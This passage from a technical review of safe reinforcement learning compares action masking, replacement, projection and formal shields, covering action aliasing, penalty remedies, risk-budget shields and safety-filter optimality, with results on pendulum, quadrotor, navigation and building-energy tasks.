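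The pendulum results add little to the ranking. Most configurations scored between −0.06 and −0.15, with standard deviations of about 0.07 or more, and the unprotected agents did just as well. The results do confirm that using the safe action tuple can hurt performance. Continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 with it and −0.06 with the naive tuple.

A more basic limitation is that both tasks reward the agent for staying in the middle of the safe set. Safety and performance therefore rarely conflict, and a random safe action often helps with the task. They are more likely to conflict when, for example, a car has to pass close to an obstacle.

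### Action aliasing

The later paper by Markgraf and colleagues helps explain why agents can struggle to learn with projection. At s = 0.7, projection turns proposals of 0.3 and 0.5 into the same action, 0.2. Both lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from them that 0.3 was closer to being safe. They call this problem "action aliasing".

Many algorithms improve the policy by following the slope of the Q-function, so flat regions cause trouble. In the example, the best action is −0.5, which takes the state to 0.2. An accurate Q-function is flat for actions between 0.2 and 0.5. An agent that proposes 0.4 has no slope to follow back towards the safe actions, so it must rely on random exploration to discover that smaller values are better. With several action components, the Q-function is flat only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the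 safe set, so the agent can still improve along the boundary.

Aliasing can't fully explain why projection did worse than random replacement, because random replacement also gives all rejected actions in a state the same expected result. Projection may do worse because it leads to states where more proposals are unsafe. From s = 0.7, random replacement leads on average to 0.55, where 15% of an untrained agent's proposals would be unsafe, while projection leads to 0.9, where half would be. The agent then receives even more records in which different proposals have the same outcome. The survey's intervention rates on the quadrotor with the naive tuple fit this account. With SAC, they were 52% for projection and 5% for random replacement, and with discrete PPO they were 46% and 2%.

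### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare the two ways to train with projection. In the first, which the survey's benchmark uses, the designer treats the projection as part of the environment. The agent proposes 0.4, the environment executes 0.2, and the learning algorithm stays unchanged. In the second, the projection becomes the last layer of the policy. The Q-function then learns only about safe actions, and the algorithm accounts for the projection when it calculates how to adjust the policy.

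Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same under both approaches. For some algorithms, the two approaches also make identical updates. A2C, an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, is one of these because it learns values only for states, not for individual actions.

With a deterministic policy such as TD3's, the approaches differ. By the chain rule, the update for a policy with built-in projection is a product of three slopes:

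By the chain rule, the change in Q per change in policy parameters equals the change in Q per change in executed action, times the change in executed action per change in proposed action, times the change in proposed action per change in policy parameters.

At a proposal of 0.4, the middle factor is zero because a slightly different proposal still gives 0.2. The whole product is therefore zero, however good the Q-function is. When the projection is part of the environment, the learned Q-function is flat in this region only to the extent that it is accurate. An imperfect estimate may still have a slope, which is sometimes useful.

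Several remedies exist. If the projection is part of the environment, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, usually

w · (proposed action − executed action)².

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for a proposal of 0.3 and 0.09 for one of 0.5, so the reward again favours 0.3. If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't remove the zero from the product. The designer can instead add the squared distance directly to the quantity that the policy update minimises. This moves proposals towards the boundary of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that predicts the total of future penalties for each proposed action and can therefore also move proposals into the interior.

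They tested these variants on a pendulum, a planar quadrotor, a navigation task with three obstacles, and control of a building's battery and heat pump. Each had seven training runs. The table shows the mean return per episode with TD3 (higher is better). For each remedy, it gives the best result among four weights w from 0.1 to 2, so it somewhat overstates how well the remedies perform.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, with penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance term | Policy, penalty critic |
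|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, building the projection into the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. The survey left open whether the policy update needs a correction for the projection. The correction makes no difference for A2C, and it seems to harm TD3 unless the designer also deals with aliasing. With a remedy, the policy approach matched or exceeded the environment approach with penalties on every task, according to Markgraf et al.'s statistical tests. The results still vary widely, with standard deviations of 6 to 17 on the quadrotor.

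The penalty in the reward worked less well than one would expect from the survey. On the quadrotor it helped TD3, and a penalty weight of w = 2 cut interventions per episode from 194 to 46. On the pendulum and in the building, the penalty lowered the return at every weight, although weights of 1 and 2 removed all interventions in the building.

For A2C, the results depend even more on the task. On the pendulum, a well-chosen penalty raised the mean return from −177 to −25, but the largest penalty weight raised it only to −156. On the quadrotor, the return rose from −66 to about −50. In the navigation task, every penalty lowered the return, from −19 to between −22 and −56. In this task, the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, next to an obstacle. An agent that explores around this action will often propose slightly unsafe actions, and a high penalty probably teaches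 it to avoid the best route.

### Choosing a method and a learning tuple

For discrete actions, Krasowski and colleagues recommend masking because it is easy to build and effective. They add that a failsafe controller is unnecessary when the safe actions can be sampled at random. In their quadrotor benchmark, random replacement scored better than masking for both DQN and discrete PPO, so a designer who already has the list of safe actions should try both methods.

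For continuous actions, Krasowski et al. found replacement the easiest method to implement. Replacement with a failsafe controller, combined with the adaption penalty, was among the best performers and needs only one safe action per state, so it still looks like a sensible starting point. They advise most designers against projection, and in 2023 they knew of no efficient general way to mask actions when the safe set is far from box-shaped.

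The advice on continuous masks is now out of date, because the convex masks by Stolz and colleagues matched or beat random replacement. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage over replacement when the safe set is not too small. The safe set averaged 70% of the action range in their navigation task, where masking won, and 25% to 28% in the quadrotor tasks. Three tasks are weak evidence for this rule, and the walking robot doesn't fit it, because masking won easily there even though only about 8% of the action range was allowed.

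The case against projection is now weaker, because at least part of its poor performance comes from a problem with known remedies. But Markgraf and colleagues did not test replacement or masking, so their results don't show that an improved projection would outperform those methods.

For learning tuples, Krasowski and colleagues recommend the adaption penalty where possible and the safe action tuple only for off-policy algorithms. Their warning against using the safe action tuple with PPO, which is on-policy, still holds. The penalty recommendation needs more care, since they caution that the penalty may need tuning on other tasks, or fail if the agent learns to avoid penalties instead of completing the task. For projection, a penalty that grows with the size of the correction is the better choice, because a constant penalty is the same for a correction of 0.3 as for one of 0.5 and leaves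 the Q-function flat between them. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones, including a test on real quadrotors.

It is therefore worth training one agent without a penalty and others with different penalty weights, then comparing them all on the original reward. A penalty in the environment adds almost no computing time. Building the projection into a TD3 policy made training on the quadrotor take 9 to 12 times as long, so a designer could try all four of Markgraf et al.'s weights in the environment in less time than one such run.

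## How the survey's categories correspond to shields

Much of the literature calls these methods shields. The word entered reinforcement learning with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017, published at AAAI in 2018). Software computes their shield in advance from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment. The shield then keeps the agent from executing unsafe actions during and after training.

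### From a specification to a set of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The agent should learn to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, half of the last rule reads

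G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

where G means "always" and each X looks one second ahead. If the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must stay closed for two more.

The software translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when a rule is violated. Its states record, for example, how recently the valve switched. The designer supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes how the water level can change. The abstraction may be coarse, but it must include every possible behavior of the real tank.

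Together, the two automata define a game with 602 states. In each turn, the environment picks an observation and the controller picks "open" or "close". The controller wins if it never reaches the error state. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can win however the environment plays. The shield allows an action exactly when it leads to a state in this region.

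The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because if the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could run empty before the valve may open again.

The winning region is the discrete counterpart of a control invariant set, and the rule for allowed actions is a safety function. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. The shield can therefore reject a truly safe action only because the abstraction is too coarse.

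### Two placements and their place in the survey

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen, passing on safe actions and replacing unsafe ones with safe ones, so it also works with a policy that no longer learns. The agent may submit a ranked list instead of a single action, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield picks a safe one itself.

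With a post-posed shield, the agent learns from the executed action and can also learn from the rejected one. Alshiekh and colleagues give the rejected action either a punishment or the reward that the executed action earned. Punishing the rejected action corresponds to the survey's "both" tuple. Giving it the executed action's reward combines the safe action tuple with the naive one, a combination the survey's benchmark doesn't include.

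In one experiment, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or a second robot that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only the agents without a shield ever received negative rewards, which were for crashes. Among the shielded agents, only the one that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best route. Those that submitted a single action or received penalties found a worse one. This task is therefore another exception to the survey's advice to use an adaption penalty.

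The survey calls masking "preemptive" and both replacement and projection "post-posed". A preemptive shield is an action mask, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a software tool, implements it by giving the agent a list of true-or-false values, one per action. A post-posed shield in the original sense is action replacement.

The survey's overview lists Alshiekh et al. only under replacement, although their preemptive shield also belongs on its short list of masking papers. This makes masking look rarer than it was and hides that the same synthesis serves both categories, with the two constructions differing only in their last step. The survey also describes the shield as substituting a random safe action when every action the agent lists is unsafe. In the original construction, the substitute is an arbitrary but fixed safe action, although the convergence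 argument also permits a fixed probability distribution.

Ranked lists also make the categories harder to distinguish. If an agent ranks all its actions by Q-value, a post-posed shield executes the safe action with the highest value. A masked agent that always takes the best available action would execute the same action.

### What the survey adds and what it leaves out

The original shield chooses among a finite number of actions. The survey extends the idea to continuous actions, adds projection, and separates how to handle unsafe actions from how to verify them.

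The survey covers shield synthesis in only a few sentences about automata and model checking. It excludes probabilistic shields, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, because they don't give hard guarantees. It gives partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state, just a brief reference to particle filtering. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* presents a shield for this case. The underlying computation can take exponential time in the worst case, but methods based on satisfiability solvers, which search for solutions to logical formulas, scale well in practice.

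### Border cases and competing names

The survey classifies the method of Shao and colleagues as replacement. The method tries random actions near a rejected one and executes the closest safe sample, so its result looks more like projection. Suppose the agent in the one-dimensional example proposes 0.4 at s = 0.7, and the samples are 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.3. The method executes 0.15, while exact projection gives 0.2, and the difference tends to shrink with more samples. This classification makes sense computationally, because the method solves no optimisation problem, but it doesn't fit the survey's own formula, in which the replacement ψ(s) depends only on the state. The finding that all rejected actions in a state have identical consequences therefore doesn't apply to this method or to ranked lists.

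Other papers use "shield" more loosely. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) divides shields into preemptive and post-posed and counts projection as post-posed, so the term covers all three of the survey's categories. Control engineers more often speak of safety filters or run time assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats shielding as another name for run time assurance. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) has a single entry for "Safety Shield / Filter", which may override the agent's action with a default action or the closest safe one.

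*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields, which come from a finite abstraction, from filters, which use an invariant set to work directly on the original, often continuous, system. Other papers don't make this distinction. For example, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses "shield" for a filter built on invariant sets. Readers therefore can't tell much from the name alone about how a method changes actions or how strong its guarantee is.

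### A shield with a risk budget

Some tasks have no completely safe policy. A robot on a slippery floor, for example, can always slide the wrong way. A designer can then limit the total probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Limiting the risk of each step is not enough, because a hundred steps with a 1% risk each give a 63% risk overall. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives a method for enforcing a limit on total risk in finite decision processes whose safety-relevant transition probabilities are known.

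They first compute β(s), the smallest probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from s. Ordinary value iteration approaches this number from below and could understate the risk, so they use a variant that yields an upper bound. They then add a risk budget q to each state, starting at p. With each action a, the agent also chooses a budget α(s′) for every possible next state, subject to

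Σ P(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q and α(s′) ≥ β(s′).

The first condition keeps the expected future risk within the current budget. The second gives every next state a budget that some policy can meet.

Suppose q = 0.05 and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1, where β(A) = 0.01 and β(B) = 0.3. The action needs a budget of at least 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.039, so the shield allows it, and the agent can distribute the remaining 0.011. If q were 0.03, the agent could take this action only with a probability below 1, mixing it with a safer action.

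Hamel-De le Court et al. prove that every policy in the enlarged process that depends only on the current state and budget keeps the total risk at or below p, even before any learning. They also prove that the best policy in this process is optimal for the original problem if β is exact. If β is approximate, the return approaches the optimum as the approximation improves, provided some policy is strictly safer than required. For p = 0, the shield is almost the same as that of Alshiekh et al. Hamel-De le Court et al. say that the earlier probabilistic shield by Jansen et al. has no formal guarantee for the whole policy and can exceed the risk limit in practice.

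In tests with PPO, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training in all six environments. The largest was a Pacman game with a 1% limit, whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The agent earned more reward than two standard algorithms with soft constraints. It learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO when the shortest route to the goal was dangerous, because it had to find a detour.

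*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the strong assumption that transition probabilities are known. It uses sets of possible probabilities instead. When these sets are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

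### Choosing the replacement by predicted return

The survey left open how much the choice of replacement action matters. Jin and colleagues address this with a shield that looks for the safe action with the best predicted return. They assume a finite set of states, a safety controller that supplies at least one safe action, and a model of the environment. Their agent learns with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also uses simulated experience, and they add the shield only after training.

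At each step, the software checks whether the agent's policy stays safe over a short prediction horizon set by a number N. If the policy doesn't stay safe, the software copies the Q-values of all states within reach and updates the copy by simulating further steps, with the shield correcting every unsafe action. The agent then picks an action from the updated copy, usually the one with the highest value. The shield checks this action again before execution, so errors in the predicted return can't compromise safety. Jin and colleagues argue that the choice is optimal if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state, nothing else in the environment moves, and the learning parameters are suitable.

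They tested the shield on two small grids that differed from the training environment. In the first, new obstacles blocked the learned route, and in the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. The table shows the number of steps to the goal divided by the smallest possible number, averaged over six starting cells.

| Method | Blocked route | Closed gate | Seconds of computing per step (blocked route / gate) |
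|---|---|---|---|
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with "stop" | Never arrives | 1.000 | – / 0.75 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 1.073 | – / 0.86 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.15 / 0.94 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.76 / 0.97 |
| Dyna-Q retrained on the new grid | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.72 / 0.73 |

So the replacement strategy can determine whether an agent finishes its task. The simple shield did best at the gate only because waiting happened to be right, and it would also have waited at a gate that never opened. These results only partly answer the survey's question, because Jin and colleagues didn't test random replacement, which did well in the survey's benchmark, and didn't train agents with the predictive shield in place.

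Moving obstacles are a further difficulty because one that can move one cell per step might be in any of 25 cells by the third predicted step, more than half of either grid.

### Safety filters and long-run performance

Oh and colleagues ask whether a safety filter lowers the performance an agent can eventually reach. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest control invariant set. Training must start inside this set, rewards must be bounded, and the environment and filter must not change over time. The designer treats the filter as part of the environment, trains with any standard algorithm, and keeps using the same filter after training.

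The theorem has three parts. The system stays safe throughout training. An algorithm that converges for ordinary decision processes also converges with the filter, if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy combined with the filter has a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

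The proof of the last part rests on a simple observation. If f(s, a) is the filter's output, then

max Q(s, f(s, a)) over all actions a = max Q(s, a) over the safe actions,

because the filter returns only safe actions and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. In the one-dimensional example at s = 0.7, the agent can propose anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and the filter's outputs cover exactly the safe range [−0.5, 0.2]. The best available result is therefore the same with the filter as for an agent restricted to safe actions from the start.

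This covers projection and replacement by a failsafe controller. It should also cover random replacement, since an average over safe actions can't be better than the best one. It doesn't cover the survey's interval mask, because that mask rules out some safe actions.

Part of this result is not new, although Oh and colleagues call it the first of its kind. Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that learning algorithms still converge with a shield, and the optimality theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers finite processes, including the case p = 0. The main advance is that the new theorem also applies to continuous states and actions.

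Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. Computing a perfect filter was impractical, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. One version simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can come to rest safely. Over five training runs per task, this filter allowed no violations. A faster version that relies directly on a learned safety value allowed some, but fewer than the two unfiltered baselines. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded the baselines', and the simulation-based filter also sped up learning on the circling task. The experiments suggest that an approximate filter can be good enough, but they don't test the theorem itself, because neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense.

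The theorem is compatible with the survey's observation that safety and performance often trade off, as when a faster car arrives earlier but has more trouble avoiding collisions. Oh and colleagues compare the filtered agent with the best safe policy, not with an unsafe one that might earn more reward. A car limited to safe speeds still arrives later, but a perfect filter adds no further loss in the long run.

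The survey's warning about overly cautious safety functions also still applies, because such functions violate the theorem's main assumption. Suppose the reward in the one-dimensional example is highest at s = 0.8, but the designer has certified only |s| ≤ 0.5 and the filter keeps the state inside that range. The agent then cannot reach 0.8 however long it trains, even though staying near 0.8 is safe. The theorem also does not cover how fast an agent learns, so it is consistent with the differences between replacement and projection that the survey measured after limited training.
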